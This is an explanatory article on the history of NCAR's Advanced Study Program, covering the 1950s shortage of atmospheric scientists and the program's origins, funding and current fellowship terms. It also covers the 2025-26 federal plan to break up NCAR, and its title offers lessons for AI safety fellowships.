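# NCAR's Advanced Study Program and visiting scientists: how a research center trained atmospheric scientists, and what AI safety fellowships can learn from it

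## What was NCAR, and what shortage of researchers was it meant to relieve?

The Advanced Study Program offers postdoctoral fellowships, seminars and summer courses at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, Colorado. NCAR appointed its first fellows in 1964, when atmospheric science was a small field that had trouble finding recruits. People who run fellowships in AI safety (research on preventing harm from AI systems) might study the program because they too are trying to enlarge a small field quickly, largely with people who trained in something else.

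The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a nonprofit consortium of universities, manages NCAR. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that supports basic research in the United States, is NCAR's main sponsor and pays UCAR under a contract. NCAR's scientists therefore work for UCAR, and the center belongs to no single university.

UCAR at first stood for the University Committee on Atmospheric Research, a group of meteorology department heads who began meeting in February 1958. *The University Corporation and The National Center for Atmospheric Research 1960-1970* (Hallgren, 1974), a history that UCAR's trustees commissioned, describes how the committee became a corporation in March 1959 and signed its contract with NSF in June 1960. The planning document between those dates was the committee's *Preliminary Plans for a National Institute for Atmospheric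 Research* (1959), which people at NCAR came to call the Blue Book. Its appendices reprint two 1958 reports that contain most of what anyone knew about the shortage of researchers.

### The 1958 count

In 1956 the National Academy of Sciences, the body of senior scientists that advises the US government, appointed a Committee on Meteorology. Most of its members came from outside the field. The committee intended to review research, but soon decided that it could not do so without also considering the supply of researchers. Its interim report of 25 January 1958 covers both.

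The Academy committee reported that about 90 percent of working meteorologists were government employees. Of the roughly 5,300 people it counted, 2,464 were civil servants, 2,327 were in the armed forces, 347 worked in industry, and 135 worked at colleges and universities, where most basic research went on. The committee thought this concentration in government slowed the science, partly because most young scientists did not want a government or military career. It called this preference well known but offered no data for it.

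The age distribution was also uneven. About a third of all meteorologists were 35 to 39, and only about 8 percent were under 30, compared with some 12 percent of scientists generally. The committee attributed the concentration to the Second World War, when the armed services trained thousands of young people as weather forecasters. About four in five of them left the field after the war. No group of comparable size was following those who stayed, and the committee warned that the field would be short of experienced people once they left.

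The starkest comparison concerned degrees. The figures come from a survey of scientific personnel that NSF made in 1953–54:

| Field | Holding a doctorate (%) | Holding no degree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Meteorologists | 8.0 | 24.1 |
| Geologists | 16.6 | 3.0 |
| Mathematicians | 42.4 | 0.6 |
| Chemists | 47.8 | 1.5 |
| Physicists | 51.1 | 1.7 |
| Astronomers | 65.2 | 2.7 |

Part of this gap comes from who counted as a meteorologist. The survey included anyone whose employer or professional society called them one, or who called themselves one. The Weather Bureau ran a large network of field stations where much of the work was routine, and civil service rules let people rise into professional posts on experience alone. Physicists in the same survey were much more likely to be researchers or teachers. But leaving out everyone without a degree raises the share of meteorologists with a doctorate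 only to about 10.5 percent, still well below the geologists' 17 percent.

In June 1958 the university committee estimated that about 300 people with doctorates called themselves meteorologists or atmospheric physicists, and that around half of them were on university staffs. American universities had produced about ten new doctorates in the subject each year from 1953 to 1957, too few to replace the people who left. The committee wanted to double the research effort, which it estimated would take another 300 scientists, so it thought the country needed at least 50 to 60 new doctorates a year.

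### Why more money would not have been enough

Despite these figures, the survey shows that meteorologists with doctorates were well paid. Their median salary was $7,850, level with that of physicists and above those of the mathematicians, geologists and astronomers in the same table. Meteorologists without a doctorate earned a median of $5,975. The Academy committee was surprised that so few people pursued a doctorate for the higher pay, and suggested that the high salaries were a result of scarcity.

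The universities had room for more students but lacked applicants. The Academy committee found that many departments could take 50 to 100 percent more students in their existing buildings, and the university committee believed that universities could at least double their output of graduates without much new staff. The university committee's first idea, in February 1958, was a large increase in fellowships paid for by NSF. A month later, according to Hallgren's summary of the minutes, its working group on manpower reported that NSF could not reserve fellowships for one field and that universities were already failing to find enough qualified students for their assistantships (paid part-time jobs in a department that support graduate students through the degree). New fellowships would do little for departments that could not fill the assistantships they already had. Hallgren's summary doesn't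 give the number of vacancies, so it is hard to say how severe the problem was, but the finding fits the empty places that departments had described to the Academy committee.

NSF's existing awards are consistent with this. Of about 900 fellowships it had granted in six years, at every level from graduate student to faculty, six went to meteorologists. The Academy committee guessed that meteorology students did not know they could apply, and it did not conclude that NSF was unfair to the field.

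"The problem is to get the students," the committee wrote. It explained that students needed years of physics, mathematics and chemistry before they could seriously study meteorology, and by then they had often decided to become physicists. Few universities taught meteorology, and most students knew the meteorologist only as the weatherman on television. The university committee found that even science undergraduates thought of meteorology as routine forecasting and didn't know that it contained unsolved problems in fluid dynamics. Its remedies were meant to publicize the field as much as to fund students. They included touring lecturers and a small number of well-paid private fellowships, first awarded in 1959. The committee hoped the fellowships would attract many more good applicants than it could fund, so that departments could offer assistantships to the rest.

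Both committees also wanted much more funding for university research, and wanted it to be steadier. In the autumn of 1957 a ceiling on government spending had ended a substantial number of university research contracts, and the Academy committee believed that this had put off promising students. But even a well-funded department needed three to five years after the bachelor's degree to turn a student into a competent researcher, so a plan that depended on students alone could not have doubled the field before the mid-1960s.

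That left people who were already scientists. Alongside more support for the universities, the Academy committee recommended a national institute, partly to "tap the far larger reservoir of scientific manpower" in physics, chemistry and mathematics. The institute could offer a physicist a career in atmospheric research straight away. It would also attract scientists by owning the aircraft, radar and large computer that no single department could justify. The university committee agreed, with a qualification that matters for everything NCAR did later about training. It argued that the problems of the atmosphere differ in kind from those of a laboratory science, and that a substantial fraction of the researchers would need extensive training and experience in geophysics.

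### A center that might drain the universities

An institute meant to attract scientists to the field would also attract meteorologists. When 21 scientists met on 31 January 1958 to discuss the Academy committee's report, they approved of an institute but accepted that it might at first take staff from the universities. Only Columbus Iselin, of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, opposed it, because he thought it unwise to push ahead at that time.

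The planners replied that the institute would protect departments. A university that studied hurricanes or the circulation of the whole atmosphere by itself would need a fleet of aircraft and a large staff, and the project would overwhelm its teaching. Moving such work to a shared center would let departments stay the size that suited education. This argument is sound for equipment but weaker for staffing, because the scientists best able to start the center were mostly the ones the departments depended on.

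The argument came to a head in April 1958, when a draft called for 300 people at the institute within five years. Henry Houghton of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who chaired the university committee, and Morris Neiburger of the University of California at Los Angeles, a member, objected that a staff of that size would strip the universities of professional meteorologists. Horace Byers of the University of Chicago cut the figure to 200 and added that many of these would be engineers, computer staff and technicians. The June 1958 report proposed 100 research scientists by 1965 and 100 other professionals to run the facilities, plus support workers, whom it did not count.

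By February 1959 the planned staff had risen again, to 550, with 108 scientists, 206 technical and professional people and 236 support workers. But the number of scientists, which was what worried the universities, had hardly changed. The University Committee on Atmospheric Research expected about half of the scientists to come from the atmospheric sciences, and about half of those to be visitors, so the permanent staff would need only 25 to 30 atmospheric scientists by 1965. The planners pointed out that universities, at ten new doctorates a year, would produce about twice that many in the meantime.

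The calculation is reassuring only if those graduates weren't needed elsewhere, and eight months earlier the same committee had said that ten a year were too few to replace normal losses. If the center had recruited all of its 25 or 30 permanent atmospheric scientists from universities, it would have taken between a sixth and a fifth of the roughly 150 research scientists then on their staffs. The planners seem to have known that there were barely enough scientists. They spread recruitment over six years, starting with eight scientists, and said that the supply limited the pace.

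The universities also worried about losing research money. In July 1958 they wrote to the Departments of Defense and Commerce, which then paid for much of their research, asking them not to cut this funding once an institute existed. In September 1959 the National Science Board, which governs NSF, approved a small planning staff but had reservations about any central facility and preferred to put the effort into the universities. UCAR's trustees responded by temporarily replacing "National Institute" with "University Center" in the proposed institute's name.

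NCAR began recruiting in earnest in 1961 under its first director, the solar astronomer Walter Orr Roberts. Hallgren notes that this displeased some heads of university departments, but she does not say how many scientists they lost. At least one source of staff took no one from the meteorology departments. At the end of 1961, UCAR merged with the High Altitude Observatory in Boulder, which Roberts had run. The observatory had about 14 scientists with doctorates and mostly studied the sun.

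### Visitors and postdoctoral fellows

The planners' main answer to the fear of a drain was to keep much of the scientific staff temporary. In June 1958 the university committee wanted most of these scientists to be "transient or only quasi-permanent". It thought one of the best ways to attract able people from any discipline was to offer them a year or two on a hard problem, with good equipment, while on leave from another job. A chemist who would never resign a professorship to study clouds might well study them during a sabbatical. The institute would get a wider range of skills than it could hire, and the visitors would take what they had learned back to their departments.

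By February 1959 "the major portion" had become half. The permanent half was to give the research direction and continuity. When UCAR's officers interviewed Roberts in 1960, he agreed with them that the center should have a permanent staff and its own research.

The 1959 plan defined a visiting scientist as someone on sabbatical from a university, on leave from a regular employer, or there as an invited guest. The visit might last a few months or several years, but the visitor had a permanent position elsewhere and was expected to return to it. A department that lent a professor would get the professor back, so the visits took little from the field as a whole. The arrangement also limited how much visitors could relieve the shortage, because a visiting meteorologist did not add to the number of meteorologists, and a visiting physicist did so only by staying interested in the atmosphere after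 going home.

A postdoctoral fellow is a researcher with a recent doctorate who holds a paid, temporary research post. Unlike a visiting scientist, a fellow usually has no job to return to and has not yet settled on a line of work. Fellowships had an obvious appeal for a field in meteorology's position in 1958. A new physics PhD had already done the years of study that kept students away from the subject, could spend a year or two learning about the atmosphere, and would then need a job, possibly in one of the departments that were short of staff. Nobody in 1958 had evidence on whether such people would stay in the field.

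The planners wrote surprisingly little about postdoctoral training. The Academy committee observed that postdoctoral fellowships could draw in scientists from related fields, but made no recommendation about them. The 1959 plan reserved perhaps half of the 108 scientific posts for people below senior rank, partly so that younger researchers from many disciplines could get to know atmospheric problems, but its only provision for postdoctoral study was that the institute might offer some places. NCAR's staff did not list short postdoctoral appointments among the center's goals until November 1961, in a ten-year plan.

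## How did the Advanced Study Program begin?

UCAR awarded its first fellowships in March 1959, more than a year before NCAR existed, and gave them to graduate students. The Advanced Study Program, which is for scientists who already have a doctorate, began four or five years later. The two ran side by side through the 1960s.

Hallgren is the main source for both. She wrote her history for UCAR from trustees' minutes, letters, NCAR's annual reports and interviews she recorded with people involved in the early years. She is dependable on dates, votes and sums of money, but minutes rarely record why people wanted something, and she seldom adds motives they omit.

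### UCAR's graduate fellowships

The university committee started looking for private money for fellowships in the spring of 1958, after it learned that NSF could not reserve fellowships for one field. In May Seymour Hess of Florida State University, who chaired the committee's manpower group, reported that the Ford Foundation gave no fellowships but that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation might pay for ten at $4,000 each. He said Sloan's trustees would need persuading, and letters from prominent scientists would help. By October the committee had asked Sloan for $45,000.

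In January 1959 the committee sent out 2,500 announcements. Fifty-nine people applied, and in March a panel under Hans Neuberger of Pennsylvania State University chose four of them. Hallgren doesn't say whether Sloan provided the money, or why the panel made four awards rather than ten. Still, the number of applicants was encouraging for a field whose departments could not fill their assistantships. The committee had hoped that some of the unsuccessful applicants would take up the empty places, but Hallgren doesn't report what happened to the other 55.

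The scheme later lapsed, and UCAR restarted it in 1963 with $20,000 from the Kettering Foundation. A three-person committee that included NCAR's associate director, Philip Thompson, awarded two fellowships that year and one more in 1964. In October 1964 the Max C. Fleischmann Foundation of Nevada gave $30,000, which kept the fellowships going through the 1965–66 and 1966–67 academic years. In the fall of 1968 the Public Service Company of Colorado gave $7,500 over three years, and IBM gave $500. These gifts weren't enough, so in January 1970 the trustees moved $15,000 out of UCAR's reserve to pay for the following academic year.

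The private gifts from 1963 onward totaled $58,000, enough for 14 fellowships at $4,000 each over seven or eight years. Grants on that scale may have been useful as publicity, but they were too small to relieve the shortage.

### From a goal to a proposal

NCAR's own plans concerned people who had finished their doctorates. Roberts's senior staff began writing a ten-year plan in the spring of 1961, shortly before the center moved into its first rooms, in an armory at the University of Colorado, and finished it in November. One of its five goals was to "broaden opportunities in postdoctoral work through short-term appointments to the NCAR staff", which they expected to strengthen research nationwide. The other four concerned large cross-disciplinary research, shared facilities, national planning and international cooperation. Hallgren's summary of the plan gives no number of postdoctoral posts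 and no budget for them, and its account of the universities is mostly about exchanging staff.

Two years later NCAR had visitors from many institutions, but most of them stayed for a summer or less. Hallgren writes that both the visiting scientist program and the postdoctoral fellowships needed to be strengthened. Her wording suggests that NCAR already had a few postdoctoral fellows by then, though she doesn't say how many.

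NCAR responded in the fall of 1963 by proposing a new program. Senior scholars would lead a series of formal lecture-seminars on advanced research topics, and about ten scientists a year would come on one-year appointments to take part. Some would be recent PhDs, and others would have held a doctorate for longer but had little chance to do research since. Hallgren doesn't say who NCAR had in mind for the second group, but a professor with a heavy teaching load at a small college would fit. The lectures would show the participants a wide variety of problems in the atmospheric sciences, and they would have time to pursue some in depth. NCAR also hoped the program would draw in people from allied sciences.

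The 1961 goal had been about jobs, and the new proposal sensibly added teaching. A short staff appointment would not have given a physicist the training in geophysics that the planners of 1958 had thought necessary. A newcomer would probably have learned whatever the nearest research group was doing. Lectures across the whole field could teach people enough to choose their own problems.

The weak point was the length of the appointment. A new physics PhD already knew most of the necessary mathematics, but had only twelve months to attend the lectures, choose a problem and work on it. Someone who arrived in September would also have to start looking for the next job well before the year ended.

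Ten people a year equaled the country's whole annual output of doctorates in atmospheric science in the mid-1950s. UCAR's founding members had been almost the only universities with doctoral programs in the field, but by 1962 a trustees' committee counted 20 to 25 institutions with an interest in it. About ten of them wanted to join the corporation. Fellows who finished a year at NCAR would therefore have had more departments to apply to than the planners of 1958 could have expected.

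It is not quite clear when the seminars started. The caption to UCAR's photograph *Early NCAR postgraduate seminar, 1963* describes a lecture and seminar series that NCAR launched that year for recent postgraduates and that soon evolved into the Advanced Study Program. The series may have been a trial that led to the proposal, or the proposal's first installment. UCAR dates the program to 1964. Its *A seedbed of greatness* (2014) marked the program's fiftieth anniversary and named Thompson as the founder.

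### Why Thompson?

In October 1963 UCAR's trustees authorized Roberts to put Thompson in charge of the new program and, if necessary, to relieve him as head of the Laboratory of Atmospheric Sciences. The laboratory was NCAR's main research division and studied weather, air chemistry and cloud physics. Thompson, one of three associate directors under Roberts, had run it since NCAR set up its divisions in 1962.

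Thompson had spent much of his career in the Air Force working on numerical weather prediction, or forecasting by solving the equations of the air's motion on a computer. According to the career summary published with his American Institute of Physics interview, he headed the development division of the Joint Numerical Weather Prediction Unit from 1954 to 1958 and then led a project at the International Meteorological Institute in Stockholm. He was still a lieutenant colonel in Sweden when Roberts nominated him as associate director in October 1960. The Air Force assigned him to Boulder from July 1961, and he retired in September 1962.

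Hallgren gives no reason for choosing Thompson beyond the need for someone to lead the program. One reason may be that Thompson had joined the graduate fellowship committee that same year, so he was already choosing young scientists for UCAR. A program built on lectures by senior scholars may also have appealed to him because of a lecture he had heard by Carl-Gustaf Rossby, later co-chairman of the National Academy's Committee on Meteorology. That lecture confirmed his choice of meteorology, according to the abstract of NOAA's *Philip Thompson* (1987), an interview he gave late in life.

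Roberts may instead have wanted someone else to run the laboratory. Thompson's successor was William Kellogg, a meteorologist from the Rand Corporation, a think tank. In NCAR's *Interview of William Kellogg* (1987), he called himself a believer in team research. He recalled that when he arrived in July 1964, the laboratory had about 30 scientists, a very competent group for which he credited Roberts and Thompson. But most of them worked on their own subjects, as academics usually did. Chemists who had sampled the air could not tell him where it had come from, and he eventually got two meteorologists to work with them more or less full time. Annual retreats were held for years to encourage this sort of collaboration, but he admitted that they were not entirely successful.

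If Roberts wanted big joint projects from the laboratory, Kellogg was a natural choice. Kellogg mentioned no dissatisfaction with Thompson, but he was Thompson's successor and was talking to the center's own interviewers 23 years later, so he might have kept quiet about any. The simplest explanation is probably right, that Roberts thought the program deserved a senior scientist and could get Kellogg for the laboratory. Kellogg's arrival date also fits Hallgren's account. He came nine months after the trustees' vote, and Thompson may have been responsible for both the laboratory and the program in the meantime.

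Kellogg and Thompson oversaw rather different kinds of work. Kellogg once asked a good researcher to leave because he would work only on gravity waves (waves that form when air rises and sinks back under its own weight) and did not interact with anyone else. Thompson's fellows were supposed to find a problem that interested them and pursue it. A fellow could be as solitary as that researcher and still meet the program's requirements, at least for a year.

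Thompson returned to the laboratory in 1967 as head of its new Atmospheric Dynamics Department. Hallgren doesn't say whether Thompson also continued to direct the program.

### Three fellows, then ten

NCAR made three postdoctoral appointments in 1964 instead of the ten it had planned. Three newcomers were noticeable at a center whose main laboratory had about 30 scientists, but the program was small for one run by an associate director. Its own annual report, *Annual report advanced study program* (1964), survives as a draft in the center's archive.

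Hallgren attributes the shortfall to a general lack of funds, and the budget figures support this. For the fiscal year that began in July 1964, the trustees had approved a request for $13.6 million for operations and $11.3 million for a large computer. NSF dropped the computer almost immediately. The operations request shrank in stages to $7.8 million, a little over half the original amount.

But postdoctoral fellows were cheap. At the 1953–54 median salary for a meteorologist with a doctorate, the seven missing fellows would have cost about $55,000, or 0.7 percent of NCAR's budget. Salaries had risen in ten years and fellows also needed offices and computer time, but even at double the price the seven would have taken less than 1.5 percent. "Lack of funds" must therefore have meant that NCAR put other things first. It was still hiring its permanent staff, had leased a computer in November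 1963, and was setting up an aircraft facility. In June 1964 it signed a contract of nearly $4.6 million for its permanent laboratory on a mesa above Boulder. A program that had not started yet was probably easier to cut than any of these.

UCAR also had some discretionary money. In January 1963 the trustees had created a Venture Fund from the fee that NSF paid UCAR for managing NCAR, and had allowed Roberts to spend up to $20,000 of it outside the normal programs. The first commitment was to a six-month post at NCAR, named after Rossby, for a distinguished visiting scholar. In 1964, after a federal ruling stopped NCAR from leasing aircraft with NSF money, Roberts committed $28,587 from the fund to four months' use of a plane. At the 1953–54 salary, that sum would have paid three fellows for a year, with some left over.

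NCAR had few other sources of money. In April 1964 the trustees confirmed that they intended NSF alone to fund NCAR's operations, except for special items. Roberts had argued for this policy because he thought that one agency with full responsibility for NCAR would be a steadier sponsor than several with partial responsibility, and that NCAR would compete less with the universities for project grants. As a result, when NSF's allocation fell short, the center could not simply ask the Navy or the space agency to pay for a few fellows. Private gifts were always acceptable, but the Fleischmann Foundation's $30,000 that October went to the graduate fellowships.

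The program reached its planned size two years late. NCAR made five appointments for 1965–66 and ten for 1966–67, for a total of 18 in the first three years, compared with about 30 in the proposal. These are appointments, so the number of people may be slightly lower if anyone stayed for a second year. NSF's allocation to NCAR had recovered to $10.32 million for the fiscal year that began in July 1965. By then the program was running seminars every spring and fall, and in 1966 it added summer colloquia for graduate students.

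The growth came while UCAR's member universities were arguing about what NCAR was for. They had formed a Council of Members in 1964, and one task of its Evaluation and Goals Committee was to work out how to evaluate the postdoctoral fellowships. NCAR reported on the program to the committee (NCAR, 1966). In March 1966 the committee appraised NCAR as a whole and concluded that the center's main objective should be major research achievements. Roberts and several council members objected that NCAR had been set up to improve atmospheric research everywhere and to respond to the universities' needs.

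The program suited both sides, though Hallgren's summary of the appraisal includes no verdict on the fellowships. The committee wanted a substantial fraction of NCAR's research staff to turn over in an orderly way, and one-year appointments produced such turnover automatically. People who thought NCAR existed to serve the universities could point out that it was giving young scientists experience they could take to a department. Hallgren's account gives no sign that anyone opposed the program, which may be why it could double in size while the rest of the center was under criticism.

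### The Fleischmann Building

NCAR's staff moved into the new laboratory on the mesa in the fall of 1966. Tight budgets had forced the planners to cut the building back severely, and the staff of the High Altitude Observatory had to stay in their old quarters on the University of Colorado campus. NSF did not provide money for further construction, and by 1968 the building funds had been cut from NCAR's budget request three years in a row. The trustees suggested that Roberts, by then UCAR's president, look for money elsewhere.

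In January 1967 Roberts asked the Fleischmann Foundation to pay for a building for the Advanced Study Program, and that spring it gave $100,000. The gift owed a good deal to a relationship that began before NCAR existed, when Roberts was at the High Altitude Observatory. The foundation had been the largest contributor to the observatory's building in Boulder and had given the last of the money for a new solar telescope, before its gift to the graduate fellowships in 1964.

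The architect was I. M. Pei, whose firm had also designed the main laboratory. The plans turned out to need more than $100,000, and the foundation raised its gift. When work began in September 1968, UCAR had collected the following:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fleischmann Foundation | $125,000 |
| UCAR's reserve fund | $25,000 |
| El Pomar Foundation | $25,000 |
| Contractors who worked on the building | $2,800 |
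| Total | $177,800 |

The Fleischmann Foundation provided 70 percent of this sum, which was about 4 percent of the contract price of the main laboratory. Hallgren doesn't explain why Roberts asked for a home for the program when other parts of NCAR were also short of space. A foundation might well rather pay for a small building for young scientists that would carry its name than for a few more rooms in a federal laboratory.

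UCAR had to get the land for the building from the government. In 1961 NSF had insisted on holding title to the entire site, against the wishes of UCAR's trustees, but had said it would consider granting UCAR a piece if it ever raised private money for something outside the NSF contract. In 1968 NSF gave UCAR one acre on that basis. The government could buy the acre back at any time, and after 25 years UCAR was to return it with the building, free of charge. NSF agreed to pay for maintenance and running costs in the meantime.

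The program moved into the Fleischmann Building in July 1969 and shared it with the office of UCAR's president. That year NCAR also resumed renting space from the University of Colorado, for staff of the observatory and the facilities division it had no room for elsewhere.

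## How does a fellowship work, and is it still running?

The Advanced Study Program was still recruiting at the end of 2026, 62 years after NCAR appointed its first three fellows. NCAR closed the latest round of applications on October 25 and plans to make its offers by April 2027. The center may not exist in its present form when those fellows arrive. In December 2025 the White House announced that NSF would break NCAR up, and UCAR has been fighting part of the plan in court since March 2026.

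A fellowship now lasts up to two years instead of the one year that NCAR proposed in 1963. The current terms are in *Vital, integrated research in Earth system science*, the 2026 call for applications from NSF NCAR, as the center is now called. The previous call, *Prospective Applicants*, came out in July 2025, five months before the White House announcement.

| | 2025 call | 2026 call |
|---|---|---|
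| Deadline for applications | September 1, 2025 | October 25, 2026 |
| Offers no later than | April 2026 | April 2027 |
| Latest starting date | January 25, 2027 | January 31, 2028 |
| New fellows | about 8 | about 7 |
| Stipend, first year | $80,480 | $82,650 |
| Stipend, second year | $83,270 | $85,520 |
| Travel money per year | at least $3,500 | at least $3,500 |

### Applying

A chemist who expects to finish a doctorate in the summer of 2027 and wants to study wildfire smoke can apply to NCAR before receiving the degree, as long as they complete the defense and all thesis revisions before the fellowship starts. The doctorate must be in an area related to NCAR's work, but NCAR interprets this broadly. It invites physicists, chemists, applied mathematicians and computer scientists, as well as economists, geographers and specialists in science education.

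The program is now mainly for people early in their careers. NCAR considers applicants more than five years past the doctorate case by case, and in 2025 it added that it did not generally encourage them to apply. The 1963 proposal also included people with older doctorates.

To apply, the chemist would fill in a questionnaire and send a cover letter of up to two pages, a research proposal of up to three and a CV of up to three. The proposal has to explain what the chemist would study, why NCAR is a good place to do it, and what the research's "broader impacts" would be, which is NSF's term for benefits to society.

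NCAR's scientists can give applicants general guidance and explain the center's priorities, but they can't help write a proposal or comment on a draft. NCAR doesn't explain the rule, but it makes sense because the selectors look above all for originality and independence, and a proposal polished by a future mentor would be poor evidence of either. Applicants whose advisers know people at NCAR presumably still have an advantage. The program's staff try to reduce it by introducing applicants to suitable scientists on request, and in September 2026 they held online question sessions for applicants and one for university faculty.

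In 2025 applicants had to name one or two NCAR laboratories that suited their research and explain why. The 2026 call has no such instruction. In both years NCAR used the questionnaire to decide which of its scientists should assess each application, so the laboratories have a say in who is chosen even though the program runs the competition. The main criteria are scientific capability, potential for leadership, commitment to working with others, and the match between an applicant's interests and the research opportunities at NCAR. NSF NCAR's *ASP Postdoctoral Fellowship Program*, an undated general description, adds that the program tries to assemble fellows from varied universities and backgrounds and encourages applications from under-represented groups, but NCAR left this out of both calls.

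In 2014 the program took ten fellows a year from 120 to 130 applicants, or about one in twelve. *NCAR's Program for Young Scientists Celebrates 50 Years of Innovative Weather Research* (Byrne, 2014), a story for the forecasting company AccuWeather, attributed the figures to Chris Davis, then the program's director. NCAR gave no applicant numbers in its 2025 or 2026 calls. If the same number of people still apply, seven places would mean about one in 18 gets in, but the threat to the center may have discouraged some people from applying, and a shortage of other research jobs may have led more to apply. NCAR also considers applicants for its other postdoctoral jobs, so those who don't get a fellowship may still be hired.

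### Two years in Boulder

If the chemist gets an offer, the fellowship will probably start in October 2027. Fellows have to move to Boulder and work at NCAR full time. NSF NCAR's *ASP Postdoctoral Fellowship application questionnaire* requires applicants to state whether they can commute to the office three times a week, so "full time" seems to allow some days at home. NCAR helps pay moving costs for fellows who live far enough away, and offers health and life insurance. The travel money is probably enough for a conference or two a year.

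Fellows are responsible for designing and carrying out their projects, but they develop them with NCAR's scientists and engineers, some of whom act as mentors. The program's staff make introductions for fellows who don't know anyone at NCAR. Russ Schumacher of Colorado State University, a former fellow, told UCAR in 2014 that fellows largely found their own way but could turn to leading atmospheric scientists when they needed to.

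If everyone stayed for two years, about 15 fellows would be in Boulder at once. They attend the program's seminars and lectures, share their research with each other and take workshops in professional skills. Each fellow must also do some service, such as mentoring students or sitting on a committee. Ordinary postdoctoral researchers have to do little of this. It takes time from research, but it introduces the chemist to people who study the oceans or the sun, whom the chemist would never need to meet for a smoke project.

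The program's director also looks after fellows' careers. Mary Hayden, a former fellow who stayed at NCAR to work on health and climate, recalled that Maura Hagan, the director at the time, continued to support her work after the fellowship ended and after Hagan left the post. Hayden thought other fellows had the same experience. UCAR collected these recollections for an anniversary article, which was unlikely to include people with complaints.

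The second year also makes the job search easier than it would have been under the 1963 proposal. Universities tend to advertise in the fall for jobs that start the following year. Our chemist could apply in the fall of 2028 with a year of atmospheric research to show, and still have most of a year to finish it. Byrne reported that some fellows find jobs sooner and leave early.

### Fellows choose their own subject

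Most postdoctoral researchers work on a project that a senior scientist has already designed and won a grant for. The grant pays their salary, so the senior scientist expects them to do the work it describes. NCAR's fellows arrive with their own projects, and the program pays them from its own budget. A mentor can argue against a fellow's direction, but cannot point to a grant that pays for other work.

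Davis thought this freedom was the purpose of the program. Fellows were "rather unconstrained", he told Byrne, and he valued people who applied expertise from one field to a problem in another. One fellow, a chemical engineer, simulated individual water droplets to study how the air and the ocean interact. The method was unusual at NCAR and was relevant to how sea spray affects hurricanes. A scientist with a grant to improve a hurricane model would probably not have advertised for a chemical engineer.

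Another fellow Davis cited worked on a prototype phased array radar, which steers its beam electronically, for research aircraft. NSF later gave NCAR $91.8 million to develop such a radar, according to UCAR's *Staff News*. It is hard to say how much the fellow's work contributed to that, since NCAR already hoped to build the instrument. Davis naturally chose successes, and Byrne's story gives no count of the projects that led nowhere, though a program that encourages risky projects should have quite a few.

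NCAR somewhat narrowed fellows' research freedom in 2026. In its 2025 call, it told fellows to "choose their own research directions". In 2026 it dropped that phrase, though it still promised considerable freedom and made fellows responsible for their projects. It also told applicants to explain how their proposals fit "Building National Resilience", the first theme of the center's strategic plan. Examples included dangerous storms, wildfires, extreme temperatures, water supply and the effect of solar storms on equipment.

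The theme would suit the chemist who studies smoke better than someone with a purely theoretical question about turbulence. But NCAR accepts fundamental research that might support decisions in the longer term, and a good applicant could make that argument for almost anything in atmospheric science. The requirement may therefore change how people describe their projects more than which projects they propose, though it could discourage those who take it literally.

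In 2026 NCAR also put more weight on teamwork, adding the word "team" to its criterion about collaboration and inviting applicants to describe their experience of interdisciplinary teams. William Kellogg had likewise wanted NCAR's scientists of the 1960s to work together more.

### The program has no science of its own

NCAR's laboratories each cover an area of research, but the Advanced Study Program does not, and it has no research group to staff. Its mission, as quoted in *NCAR Advanced Studies Program Fellowships*, a notice from the Earth Science Women's Network (ESWN), is to work "across scientific disciplines in support of other NCAR units". Its objectives also include drawing attention to timely subjects that need more emphasis and helping to organize new initiatives.

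This makes it easier for the program to let fellows choose. If Thompson had set it up inside his old laboratory, its director would have had a reason to admit people who could help finish the laboratory's projects. With no laboratory of its own to favor, the program can take a solar physicist one year and a geographer the next, or place a fellow between two laboratories. The laboratories also have little reason to see it as a rival, since they help choose the fellows and someone else's budget covers the salaries.

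The program's weakness is that it depends on the laboratories for nearly everything except money. Fellows need the laboratories' scientists as mentors and often need their instruments or computer models, and the program's staff can ask for these but have none of their own. Applicants whose subject no one at NCAR works on will score badly on the matching criterion, however good they are. In practice, fellows choose freely among the subjects NCAR can support. That choice is wide because the center has specialists in subjects from clouds to the sun, but it would be much narrower if the center lost some of them.

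### The plan to break up NCAR

On December 16, 2025, Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, announced that NSF would be "breaking up" NCAR. Good Morning America reported that he called NCAR one of the country's largest sources of "climate alarmism". Vought said the government would move any vital activities elsewhere. Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist at Texas Tech University, compared the plan to taking a sledgehammer to a keystone, in a post quoted by Scientific American.

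NCAR was vulnerable because it relies mainly on NSF for funding, as Roberts had wanted. It now also gets substantial money from other agencies, foreign governments and companies.

Congress was more supportive. In a December 22 letter to the appropriations committees, published by Rep. Neguse's office (2025), members of both parties supported continued funding for the center. On January 8 the House voted 397 to 28 for a spending package that included NSF, according to the University of Colorado's *Overview of the Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development* (2026). The package rejected most of the president's proposed cuts to science, and Eos reported that it reached his desk on January 22. Language accompanying the package called for more congressional oversight of research facilities. Science Societies noted that people assumed this referred to NCAR, although the text did not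 name it.

The next day NSF asked for public comment on whether to transfer NCAR's supercomputing center in Cheyenne, Wyoming, to another operator, transfer two research aircraft, and redefine what NCAR studies. CNN (2026) reported that NSF indicated support for NCAR's weather programs but did not list climate research among the work that would continue. James Hurrell, a former director of NCAR, and other prominent scientists told NSF that dismantling NCAR would be against the national interest.

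NSF had set a deadline of March 13 for comments. On February 12 one of its officers told UCAR that NSF had already decided to transfer the supercomputer, according to *Judge Temporarily Blocks Transfer of NCAR Supercomputer* (Zhang, 2026), a report for the American Institute of Physics. UCAR sued NSF and three other federal agencies on March 16.

On June 1 Judge R. Brooke Jackson granted a preliminary injunction, which stops the transfer while the case continues. He found that NSF had probably acted illegally, because it gave no reason for the decision and did not follow its own process for hearing objections. He also thought a dispute between the administration and Colorado might have been the real motive. In December President Trump had demanded that the governor release Tina Peters, a former county elections clerk in prison for tampering with voting machines.

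The injunction preserves the status quo for the supercomputing center, according to UCAR (2026), but it does not settle what happens to the aircraft or to NCAR's research. *A judge said the Trump administration can’t dismantle a weather research center* (Waldman, 2026) reported three days later that staff were leaving, equipment had been up for sale and several important projects had paused, perhaps for good. In August the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, filed a broader lawsuit arguing that the administration has no authority to close NCAR at all (Clark, 2026, *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research*).

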